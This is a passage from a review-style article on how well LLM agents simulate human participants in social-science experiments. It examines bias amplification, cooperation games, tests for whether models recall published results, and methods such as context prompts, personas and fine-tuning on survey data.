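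The pull also differs between models. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents discuss which disease fitted a list of symptoms. With Llama 3.1 70B, the group's confidence in the correct disease often rose above any member's starting level, which averaging alone can't produce. For Llama, an equation that included a hidden opinion for each agent predicted new discussions much better than the classical equations did. It was no better on average for Qwen3, and much worse for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model.

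A group of agents can amplify a shared bias as well as converge on it. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), Llama 3.2 agents converged faster and moved further towards the extremes than a classical model predicted. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites research in which interaction magnified individual biases, overturned them or created new ones, depending on group size.

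Some convergence may come from agreeableness rather than from a view about the topic. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) lists excessive agreement and avoidance of intense conflict among the common problems of simulated societies. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) tested pairs of agents instructed to take a strong stance for or against a topic. The instruction increased agreement between agents with the same preference, as expected, but also between agents with opposite preferences.

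The distortion can be modest when agents start from real data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Introvert*, simulated three Reddit discussions and compared the agents' attitudes with the real users'. Over time, the simulated population became slightly more biased and slightly less diverse than the real one.

### Human-like cooperation from different rules

A simulated group can also produce roughly the right total while its members behave unlike people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat an experiment in which hundreds of people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. A player earned 7 points when both players cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. The researchers labelled the choices "green" and "brown"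 to make the game harder to recognise.

The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 players. Cooperation varied widely between models, including between ordinary Llama models and versions modified to weaken their alignment training. For the remaining tests, they chose a Llama 4 model, whose cooperation curve was closest to the human one. Groups of players simulated by this model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off. As in the human experiment, cooperation was about the same on the grid as in a network where some players had many more neighbours than others. This match would be stronger evidence if the researchers had picked the model before seeing the results.

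Individual agents matched people less well. On the grid, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average and agents in 29%, but the standard deviation between players was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for agents. The agents also reacted differently to their neighbours. After an agent cooperated, its probability of cooperating again differed from the human figure by an average of 39 percentage points across different numbers of cooperating neighbours. After defecting, agents and people responded in opposite directions to having more cooperating neighbours.

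When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the 39-point gap shrank to 25 points and changes in cooperation on the grid followed the human pattern more closely. The rules of behaviour still didn't match those of humans, so the agents' lack of randomness can't fully explain the difference.

Matching a human group's total doesn't confirm that a simulation has the right mechanism, because many different rules lead to the same total. Suppose each player cooperates with probability a + bx, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round. The group settles where x = a + bx, so x = a / (1 − b). If a is 0.4 and b is 0, players ignore their neighbours and 40% cooperate. The share is also 40% if a is 0.1 and b is 0.75, although players then respond strongly to their neighbours.

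Suppose a policy raises a by 0.05. In the first group, cooperation rises to 45%. In the second, it rises to 60% because each new cooperator encourages others. A researcher who had checked only the original 40% could not know which prediction to believe. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore suggest that a matching total may be good enough for forecasting under similar conditions, but not for predicting how people would respond to an intervention.

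### Consequences for simulated policies, platforms and institutions

The same problem affects tests of social media platforms. Suppose a researcher compares a news feed that shows users posts they agree with to one that mixes opposing views. If all the agents drift towards the model's default opinion, both simulated platforms will become less polarised, and the researcher may conclude that the choice of feed hardly affects polarisation. A larger simulation would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

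Simulations of institutions can mislead when the institution's benefits depend on members making different mistakes. A committee of 30 people can outperform a single member because their errors partly cancel. If 30 copies of a model share most of their errors, the simulation will show almost no benefit from a larger committee, however much adding people would improve a real one.

Comparisons are safer when both sides have the same bias, because it cancels out. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) estimated how often this happens, using six models, 60 survey questions and 12 countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that was constant across countries, so it cancelled in comparisons between them. The remaining errors did not cancel, so the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for single countries to 16.6 for differences between countries. Among the comparisons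 with enough data for a clear verdict, 64% were still off by more than 10 points.

A bias also doesn't cancel out when it varies by group, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, where models exaggerated the differences between groups. Even a constant bias may not cancel out if the outcome has a ceiling. If simulated players already cooperate 97% of the time, no policy can raise cooperation by more than three percentage points.

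Some qualitative conclusions don't depend on simulating individuals accurately. Wu and colleagues give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which separate neighbourhoods form although all the agents follow the same simple rule. Language-model agents have reproduced this pattern even though they are rather alike. A researcher could reasonably use such a simulation to show that segregation can arise from simple preferences, but not to predict how segregated a particular city will become. However, Wu and colleagues object that when agents are nearly identical, a researcher can often calculate the outcome without a simulation.

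Differences between people matter much more when the outcome depends on a tipping point. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on collective behaviour, 100 people each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 take part. If a model gave every agent the average threshold of about 50, the simulation would have the right average, but nobody would start the riot. Of the 21 studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, nine addressed questions that depend heavily on such differences between people, and only four of those nine checked both the average and the variance.

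## Tests that separate recall from response to the situation

When a simulation matches a published human result, the match alone can't show whether the model remembered the result or responded to the situation. Researchers have five main ways to find out. They can ask the model whether it recognises the study, give the game a new cover story, change only the form of the prompt, change the payoffs, or invent a new game. Tests later in this list generally support firmer conclusions, but any of them can produce a false positive, which suggests recall when the model was responding to the situation, or a false negative, which misses recall that did occur.

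SILICA, Bin Tareaf's test suite, uses the first four. Its games are grouped into five environments, and the twelve models produced 9,115 runs.

### How closely SILICA's models matched people

Before changing anything, Bin Tareaf compared the models with published human results. SILICA uses equivalence tests, which count a match only if the data rule out a large difference. An ordinary significance test is less suitable because it can miss a real difference when the sample is small. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the model's average and the human average must lie within a margin set in advance, such as 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers or 10 for public goods contributions. People offer 40% on average in the ultimatum game, so the interval for the model's average offer must lie between 35% and 45%. An interval from 41% to 44% would pass, while one from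 38% to 47% would fail even though it contains 40%.

| Outcome | Human average | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, first round | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, final round | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator giving | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20% to 50% | 0 of 12 |

The last row uses a looser standard, since a model only had to fall within the human range. Ten language models cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in at most 7%. Much simpler programs did better. A classical learning rule cooperated in 42% of rounds, and a programmed conditional cooperator reduced its public goods contributions from 48% to 7%, much as people do. Only one language model's contributions fell, and they started at 15%.

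Some matches are also less impressive than they look. The only model that matched people's ultimatum offers had almost identical averages in every run, which suggests it made nearly the same offer each time.

Among people, the option to punish free-riders raises contributions. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, it lowered final-round contributions, by as much as 53% of the points available. The models that spent most on punishment tended to show the largest falls (rank correlation −0.84), and the two that never punished showed no change. Part of the contrast arises because people contribute little by the final round without punishment, so there is room for an increase, while several of the models were already contributing nearly everything. This explains why the models' contributions didn't rise, but not why they fell so far. A researcher who used these models to test a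 system of fines could easily have concluded that fines do harm.

These results are limited because the models are small and R1-Distill, the only reasoning model, completed only part of the tests. The human figures also come mainly from Western university students, and three of the seven rest on a single experiment.

### Asking the model whether it recognises the study

A model that identifies a study doesn't necessarily use that knowledge when it plays, a limitation that also applies to Barrie and Törnberg's recognition probe for the naming game. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model's choices are independent of memorised text, because familiar wording can influence a choice even if the model can't name the source.

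In SILICA, recognition did not predict any of the behaviour. Twelve models are enough to detect only a strong relationship, but the result suggests that a probe alone is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a simulation.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, used recognition probes in a wider audit of more than 40 published simulations. The name stands for six requirements: agents should have distinct profiles, interact with one another and keep memories, the prompt should control the outcome as little as possible, the agents should be unaware of the hypothesis, and researchers should check realism against human data. According to the audit, 90.7% of the studies broke at least one requirement. To test awareness, the researchers gave the original instructions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked what each simulation was for. The overall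 recognition rate was 47.6%, and the models often did better than human readers who didn't know the field.

Zhou and colleagues then reran five of the studies with redesigned prompts. In one study, agents spread fake news, and 56.1% of them came to believe it under the original prompt, which told them to show confirmation bias (the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs). When the researchers deleted this instruction, the share fell to 32.8%. The instruction therefore accounted for much of the original result, and memorised research isn't needed to explain that part.

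Recognition probably mattered more in a study of social balance, the theory that groups of three settle into stable patterns, such as three friends or two friends with a common enemy. The original prompt given to each agent specified who liked whom, and relationships were balanced in 60.7% of cases. In the redesign, the agents had personality profiles and had to infer the relationships from conversation, and the figure fell to 34.4%. An earlier version of the paper reported 10.9% for the redesign.

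With the original prompt, agents often cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence that they had recognised the experiment. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. An agent that isn't told who likes whom will struggle to balance its relationships, whether or not it has learned the theory. The redesign also used a program to infer friendship or hostility from the tone of the agents' descriptions, which may have made the measurements noisier.

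Two of the other reruns also weakened the original findings. Messages passed along a chain became distorted faster once the prompt no longer asked for accuracy, and agents followed the majority less when they had to infer its opinion from a discussion. The fifth rerun simulated the growth of social networks, and the redesign brought the simulation closer to Twitter data. The reruns used older models such as GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini.

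### Telling a new story with the same payoffs

A researcher can replace a game's setting, characters and labels while keeping its payoffs. If a familiar result disappears, the model may have depended on the familiar wording. But the new story may also change how people would behave. People may share more with a colleague than with a stranger, so a simulated person who does the same could be responding sensibly, and the test would give a false positive for recall. It gives a false negative when the model recognises the underlying game and recalls the answer.

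Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 cover stories for each of seven tasks, including the ultimatum and dictator games. They used some of the stories to fit an equation that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs, and applied it to a story they had held back. They compared this equation with one fitted to the held-back story itself. Their measure of the gap runs from 0, where the two equations describe the model's behaviour in the same way, to 1.

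Across four models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 70B, the average gap was 0.35. It was 0.05 for choices between lotteries and about 0.20 for the beauty contest and for games presented as payoff tables. It was between 0.46 and 0.53 for the public goods, ultimatum and dictator games and for the trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. The measure gives a worst case, so a gap of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the choices changed.

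The story therefore matters most in the games that researchers use to study fairness and cooperation. Dong and colleagues treat dependence on the story as a failure, which is reasonable for a system that makes decisions on someone's behalf. For a simulated person, it is a failure only if real people would ignore the differences between the stories, and no human subjects played the 40 versions to test this.

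Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average gap from 0.37 to 0.33, but increased it by about a fifth in the ultimatum game. Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning sometimes helps a model identify the story's underlying payoffs and sometimes gives it more opportunity to develop the story's theme, such as fairness. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested on three of the tasks, was consistently near the best result. In the games with payoff tables, it chose an equilibrium action 99.5% of the time. The test rewards this consistency, but a model that had learned to solve every payoff table as a textbook exercise, which is not how people play, would achieve it too.

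A stronger disguise replaces a game's rules with an equivalent set. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged in a square whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15, so every winning set corresponds to a line on the tic-tac-toe board. Each model played 100 games of each version. The models often adapted to the new rules, so they can't have relied only on memorised board positions.

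This is reasonable evidence against one kind of recall, though the number game is a well-known puzzle. It is not evidence of human-like play, because most people find the number version harder when they can no longer see the lines, so a faithful simulation of them should play it worse.

### Changing only the form of the prompt

SILICA includes changes that shouldn't affect anyone's choice, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order, writing the persona as a table instead of a sentence, and presenting the history of play as prose. If such a change alters the result, something besides the payoffs must have influenced the choice, and no change in the story justifies the difference.

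Testing a model by changing a question's format or the order of its options is better at finding unreliable results than at finding recall. A model that has memorised an answer thoroughly may give it in every format, so the test would miss the recall. A changed answer isn't a sign of recall either, because a model that has memorised nothing may simply prefer whichever option comes first.

In SILICA, changes of form significantly altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as a selfish persona or a moral description of the actions, did so in 56 of 111. The models were therefore mostly sensitive to things that could reasonably matter. But swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, which changes only the form, lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1. The tests could easily have missed small effects,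 since most of the altered versions had only ten runs per model.

Researchers may also underestimate the effect of an instruction they consider neutral. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. Bin Tareaf counts the instruction as a change of content because it alters what the model is asked to do, but many studies would mention it only as a technical detail.

Larger commercial models have similar problems. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as strategic players who wanted to maximise their payoffs. The copies cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was a paragraph of plain prose and 23.0% when it was a descriptive list of points, a difference of 75.2 percentage points. The largest difference between persona formats was 77.7 points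 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2. These comparisons assume that the versions mean the same thing, but a list could emphasise winning more than a paragraph does.

The same change of format had a larger effect on GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini when they played copies of themselves than when they played opponents with fixed strategies, but a smaller effect on DeepSeek. Against fixed strategies, it altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points, about a third as much as against a copy. A likely reason for the larger effect against copies is that one defection provokes another, so a small initial difference grows over the ten rounds.

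Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed political positions. Rewriting the personas from lists to prose hardly affected whether GPT-5.2 agents posted, replied or stayed silent, but it changed whom they replied to. Replies across political groups rose by about 5 percentage points, and the network ended up less divided. A test that looked only at which types of action the agents took would have missed this. Claude and DeepSeek agents showed no significant change in one of the two measures of division.

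Multiplying every payoff by the same number is another change that leaves the structure of a game intact. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) argues that this should not change cooperation at all, but reports that it did in each of five widely used commercial models. The direction of the change differed between models, and its size depended strongly on the language of the prompt. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also found that payoff scale affected three older models, including GPT-4o. The direction of that effect is uncertain because the paper's payoff table and description disagree about which option is cooperative.

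Changing the size of the payoffs can change more than a test's form, because people's choices can depend on the stakes. An effect is less likely when the payoffs are hypothetical. In lottery experiments, people became more cautious when researchers raised real stakes but not when they raised hypothetical ones.

In a position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. A simulation meant to suggest hypotheses needs only modest checks. If it is meant to explain why a social pattern occurs, its results should hold when the agents, their memory and the rules of interaction change. A simulation meant to guide policy needs the most demanding audit. By this standard, the 98.2% cooperation rate supports no general conclusion about strategic players, since the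 rate was 23.0% under another description of the same players.

### Changing the payoffs

A changed-payoff variant keeps the familiar game but alters the rewards so that the published result is no longer the profitable choice. Recalling the published result and responding to the rewards then lead to different answers. Changing only the story or the format cannot separate the two.

In SILICA's variant of the ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. If the proposer offers 37 out of 100, a responder who follows the payoffs refuses, because 40 is more than 37. A model that has memorised the usual human pattern, in which people refuse offers below about a third, accepts and loses 3 points. The two respond differently only to offers between about 30 and 40. Both would refuse an offer of 20 and accept an offer of 50.

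In the original design, the same model made and answered the offers, and seven of nine models never faced an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a test in which responders saw nine fixed offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50), each in twenty games. The test located each model's threshold, the point at which it switched from refusing to accepting, with and without the 40-point payment.

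| Effect of the 40-point payment on the threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to the profitable point | 1 |
| Moved part of the way | 2 |
| Moved in the wrong direction | 2 |
| Did not move | 3 |
| Appeared for the first time, near the usual human value | 1 |
| No threshold with the payment | 3 |

Only R1-Distill succeeded, refusing offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepting offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

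An average rejection rate would hide these differences. On this schedule, a model that follows the payoffs refuses the six offers below 40 and accepts the other three, a rejection rate of 67%. A model that refused two-thirds of the offers at random would have the same average.

Counting profitable decisions is better but can still mislead. A model that refused offers up to 30 and accepted the rest would be right about seven of the nine offers, or 78%. Bin Tareaf's threshold is 70%, so he would classify this model as following the payoffs, even though it would be wrong about 33 and 37, the two offers that matter most.

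Qwen3-32B behaved in just this way. It had no threshold in the ordinary game, but with the payment it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf calls this the clearest case of a memorised boundary. It could also be a false positive, because a slightly generous player would make the same choices. Suppose a responder values each point for the proposer at 12% of a point for itself, and the proposer gets nothing after a refusal. The responder accepts an offer x if

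x + 0.12(100 − x) ≥ 40

This is true for offers of about 32 or more. In the ordinary game, the same player would accept every offer and so have no threshold. The pattern could therefore come from alignment training instead of memory. Varying the payment for refusal would separate the two explanations. If a refusal paid 60 points, a memorised threshold would stay at about a third, while the generous player's threshold would rise to about 55.

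A model can follow the payoffs and still not behave as people do. R1-Distill offered 20% on average, half the human figure. SILICA has no human data for the changed games, so it can show whether a model responded to the new incentive, but not whether it responded as people would.

The prisoner's dilemma variant gives stronger evidence of recall. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always more profitable, including in the final round. Steady cooperation is weak evidence, since many aligned models cooperate anyway. But Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. Neither the payoffs nor a general tendency to cooperate would produce this pattern, but it matches the common textbook lesson that players defect at the end. Three of the ten models with usable results defected in the last round in this way.

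Bin Tareaf grades findings from all these tests as exploratory, robust or transferable. To be transferable, a finding must match the human average, survive the changes of form and content, and arise from the same mechanism as in people. No finding met all three criteria. The formation of naming conventions was graded robust, and everything else was exploratory. Bin Tareaf published an analysis plan about three hours before the first run, but the plan did not include this grading scheme.

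*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested newer models with a different game with changed payoffs. Two players, Row and Column, each choose one of two actions. The table gives Row's prize first and Column's second, as multiples of a base prize.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, both players choose at random. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns kq + (1 − q) on average from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. The two averages are equal when q = 1/k, so raising k from 2 to 8 should reduce Column's use of Left from 50% to 12.5%. Row's own probabilities depend only on Column's prizes, so Row should keep playing Top half the time, even though Top now offers a much larger prize.

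People don't follow this advice. In the original experiment, published in 2001, 96% of people playing Row chose Top when the prize was large. Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open-weight models. When they reasoned before answering, all six chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. Like people, they responded to the size of their own prize instead of giving the textbook answer.

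Models could have learned the human result from the published experiment. But Gemma 4, one of the open models, also chose Top almost every time when k was 4, a version the original experiment did not include. In all 16 Gemma answers that Foster read closely, the model's written reasoning calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action, in one case because it had to pick one. The match with people may instead come from turning probabilities into a single answer, which is unlikely to be how the human subjects reasoned.

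Foster also found that when k was 2, the three commercial models in Row's position chose whichever action came first in the prompt in at least 348 of 360 answers. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so the models' averages were close to 50%, the probability each action should have. A researcher who didn't separate the answers by order would have concluded that the models were choosing at random.

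Prize size had little effect in this game, as a tenfold increase changed no model's average by more than 4.4 percentage points. The commercial models are recent, but none is its developer's strongest. Neither Foster nor Ye and colleagues repeated SILICA's fixed schedule of ultimatum offers.

### Inventing a new game

A new game protects best against recall, because no results for it have been published. If a model predicts how people will play it, the model must have combined what it has learned in a new way, unless the game resembles a familiar one closely enough for the old answer to work. Poor performance is also ambiguous, because the model may have misunderstood the rules, as both Claude 3 models did in the 11–20 game.

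Teo proposes searching public training data for traces of a new game. Researchers should do this before testing any model, because someone who searches only after an unwelcome result could look harder for signs of contamination and use them to explain the result away. Teo expects models' errors in new games to resemble their answers to similar games in the training data.

New data from an old game is a much weaker test. *General Social Agents* gives the example of a dictator game with $20 to divide, in which people gave between $6 and $9. A model told to choose a random amount between $6 and $9 would predict further offers in that game very well. The instruction contains nothing about why people give, so it would almost certainly fail in a public goods game. Setting aside part of the data for validation wouldn't expose the problem, because both parts come from the same game.

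*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) asked people to judge the payoff a player could expect in 121 new games, and compared their judgements with those of several language models. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, came closer than the others both to people's estimates and to the game-theoretic values, although it was still some way from the latter. A model can improve on both measures at once wherever people's estimates are roughly correct, so to show that it simulates people, it would also have to make their mistakes. The comparison is also limited to judgements about games, which may differ from how people play them.

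Such tests are uncommon. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that researchers rarely check whether their materials overlap with a model's training data. It cites a review of 53 studies in which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios. Cost is a likely reason. A new game has no human baseline until someone recruits people to play it, and avoiding that expense is one of the main reasons for using simulated participants.

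## Methods for reducing the distortion

Researchers can try to reduce these biases by changing the prompt, the way they collect the model's answers, or the model's training, or by correcting the results afterwards. Most remedies address only one source of bias. Disguising a famous experiment, for example, has no effect on a model's preference for fair outcomes.

### Disguising the study

The simplest remedy for contamination is to replace details that the model could recognise. *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark that tests whether AI agents retain facts they find during a long search. A language model picked out the people, organisations, numbers and years in each task and invented substitutes. A program then made the same replacements throughout the questions, documents and answers. Leading models scored 0.70 to 0.85 on the original tasks from training knowledge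 alone, but close to zero on the altered tasks unless they could use the facts from the search.

Using an invented company works because each answer is an isolated fact, and the training data contains nothing about that company. Changing the names in an ultimatum game is less effective because the structure remains recognisable. Changing the numbers can alter the game.

Researchers can also remove hints about the result they expect. This takes almost no effort, and it weakened several published findings in the audit by Zhou and colleagues. But a model given too little information about a study may misinterpret it. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from an experiment by Gui and Toubia, in which 1,000 people said whether they would buy consumer goods at prices from zero to twice the usual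 amount. People bought less as the price rose, but GPT-4o was more likely to buy at a moderate price than to take the product for free. Its written reasoning described the zero price as a possible mistake. When the prompt explained that the study varied the price systematically, GPT-4o accepted the cheapest offers nearly every time and bought less as prices rose.

The explanation corrected the misunderstanding, but it also revealed that the study was about price. A model that has read about the law of demand could then produce the textbook curve without being able to predict what shoppers would do.

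### Context formation and navigation

Kong and colleagues turn such explanations into a general method with two parts. Context formation describes the whole design, including the conditions the simulated participant is not in. Context navigation gives the participant instructions for reasoning about the situation.

In their main test, four players decide one after another whether to buy a product that is worth either $3.50 or nothing. Buyers lose $1 for each period they wait, and every earlier purchase adds a period. In one condition, nobody knows the product's value. In the other, about half of the players know it, so the rest can take a queue as a sign that informed players have bought. When some players are informed, uninformed people are less willing to buy if there is no queue, and a longer wait deters them less. Results in the table match this pattern when the first figure is negative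 and the second is positive.

| | Effect of informed players when there is no queue | Change in the effect of a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| People, original experiment | −1.14 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, original instructions | 0.59 | −0.97 |
| GPT-4o, context formation only | −0.77 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o, both parts | −0.42 | 1.60 |

With the original instructions, GPT-4o calculated the expected payoff and bought only when there was no queue. Context formation alone didn't lead it to treat the queue as a sign of quality, and it still never bought after a longer wait. With both parts, it did treat the queue as a sign of quality, and both effects had the right direction, but their sizes were less accurate. GPT-4o's first effect was weaker than in any of the human experiments, and its second was nearly twice the largest human effect. Two later replications with people found −0.84 and −1.09 for the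 first effect and 0.22 and 0.69 for the second.

The full method also reproduced the direction of the main human finding in Gui and Toubia's pricing study and in a crowdfunding experiment. It did so with GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 as well. In the queue experiment, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the description of the design.

The navigation instructions are the weak point. In the queue experiment, they required the model to start with a belief, consider what the observable cue suggests and update the belief. The original study explains human behaviour by the same process, so the simulation mainly confirms that a model can follow the theory when told to. In the crowdfunding experiment, the model had to apply Bayes' rule explicitly, which few human subjects would do. For a new study, Kong and colleagues suggest basing the instructions on pilot studies or on the mechanism under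 investigation, but instructions based on the mechanism would assume the hypothesis being tested.

They also argue that if the model had memorised the human result, it would have reproduced it under the original instructions. This doesn't rule out contamination, because a prompt that describes both conditions resembles the published paper more closely and could trigger a memory that the original instructions did not.

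### Richer personas

Detailed personas are meant to reduce stereotyping and restore differences between individuals. They can be expensive to create. Park and colleagues, for example, used two-hour interviews.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested how much such detail reveals about the individual. It split each person's answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Suppose people rate one policy at 70 out of 100 on average and another at 30. If a model predicts 70 and 30 for everybody, its predictions will correlate well with a person's answers without containing any information about that person.

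In one dataset, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variation in people's deviations with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic details and 4.44% with a full record of earlier survey answers. People's inconsistency can't account for most of the unexplained variation, because 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable when people from the same pool answered a set of questions twice, about four weeks apart. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, and a general description of a person is of little use in predicting it.

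An ordinary regression explained 9.00% using the same records, so the records contained more useful information than GPT-4.1's predictions reflected. But the regression had an advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to the same question. In all four datasets, the other participants' average answer was a more accurate prediction than the language model's.

These findings suggest that some of the 85% accuracy of Park and colleagues' simulations may come from predicting how people in general answer, since that figure measures matches between whole answers, not between deviations from the typical answer. For the 11–20 game, Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans and gave their demographic details to the models as personas. The models' choices became neither more varied nor more human.

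### Asking for percentages or several answers

Jang and colleagues found that asking a model what percentage of a group would choose each option recovers some of the variety lost to narrowing. For open questions, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the researcher asks the model for five different answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Both methods need only one call to the model.

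*CogGym* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive experiments, compared percentages stated by Gemini 3.1 Pro with ten repeated answers from the same model. For experiments presented as text, the median distance from the human distribution was 0.11 with percentages and 0.29 with repeated answers. Percentages were closer in 91% of these experiments. Part of the gap may come from the small sample, since ten answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution.

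But sample size can't explain all of the difference. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that percentages were consistently more accurate than a vote among simulated individuals, even with 100 personas per group, and that accuracy hardly improved beyond 30 personas.

Making a model's answers more varied does not necessarily make them more like human answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes asking Llama 3.3 70B about destinations for flights from Indianapolis. A single request for a distribution produced 35 destinations, whereas 300 separate requests for one destination produced only two. The comparison includes no data on real travellers, so the 35 destinations could still be unrealistic. If people split 70–20–10 among three options, a prediction of 34–33–33 is much more varied than one of 100–0–0 but is further from the human split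 (a total variation distance of 0.36 compared with 0.30).

Asking for percentages doesn't prevent contamination either, because a model can recall a published percentage. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 human respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running and widely cited US survey, but between 13 and 79 on the six other survey programmes. They suspect that memorisation explains the difference.

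Percentages also don't specify how each agent in a simulated society behaves over time. If 40% of people always cooperate and the rest never do, a researcher could draw every move at random with a 40% chance of cooperation. The average would be right, but each agent would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of cooperating ten rounds in a row. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) proposes modelling the distribution first, then assigning its parts to particular characters, which would keep such differences between agents. Someone would still have to specify how the agents respond to one another.

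### Human answers as examples

Another approach is to show the model what people did. Gao and colleagues tried this with the 11–20 game after simpler changes to the prompt had rarely made models' choices more human. Those changes included telling the models to take a deep breath or reason step by step, and saying that the task was important for the user's career.

Gao and colleagues first put three example answers with explanations into the prompt. When the examples were 18, 19 and 20, the models mostly chose numbers around those. When the examples were 11, 12 and 13, the models' choices shifted to around those numbers. They compare this to a demand effect, in which human subjects work out what the experimenter wants and supply it.

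When GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could retrieve passages from Arad and Rubinstein's original paper, which reports the human results, both models came closer to the human distribution but still differed from it significantly.

Finally, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further) on the choices and explanations of the original human subjects. Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the human one. They believe it was copying the training examples, and they did not test whether it could predict choices in a new situation. The result also has little practical value by itself, because the researchers needed the human answers before they could simulate them.

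Real answers are more useful when they concern a related question. Bang and colleagues showed models some results from a poll and asked for others. This can help because a model's errors on related questions often go in the same direction. Suppose a model predicts 60% support among all voters and 70% among young voters, but a poll finds 50% overall. Adding the predicted gap of 10 points to the real figure gives 60% for young voters. If the model's two errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, this adjustment multiplies the number of respondents the prediction is worth by

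1 / [2(1 − ρ)]

The multiplier is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8, but there is no gain at 0.5. On weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions for subgroups were worth 27 respondents without help and 116 with this adjustment. They were worth 163 when the prompt included the overall result. The overall result alone was worth only 15, so the model wasn't just copying it.

Including results from other questions in the same poll in the prompt also helped. The accuracy of predictions for the whole population rose from the equivalent of 31 respondents to 38.5 with three results and 50.5 with half the survey. Results from other pollsters' surveys in the same week made almost no difference. Researchers therefore still have to run part of the survey, although asking 100 people the example questions preserved most of the gain.

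### Fine-tuning on large collections of human responses

Fine-tuning on many studies might teach a model how people behave in general rather than the results of one experiment. It directly addresses narrowing and normative bias because it trains the model to reproduce the answers people gave rather than the answers raters prefer.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, assembled SubPOP, a collection of 3,362 US survey questions with about 70,000 answer distributions for different groups. They trained four older base models on the 3,229 questions that came from Pew's American Trends Panel. For each question and group, training minimised

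Σ p_people · ln(p_people / p_model)

where the sum runs over the answer options. Like ordinary text training, this penalises a model for missing any common answer, so minority opinions count too.

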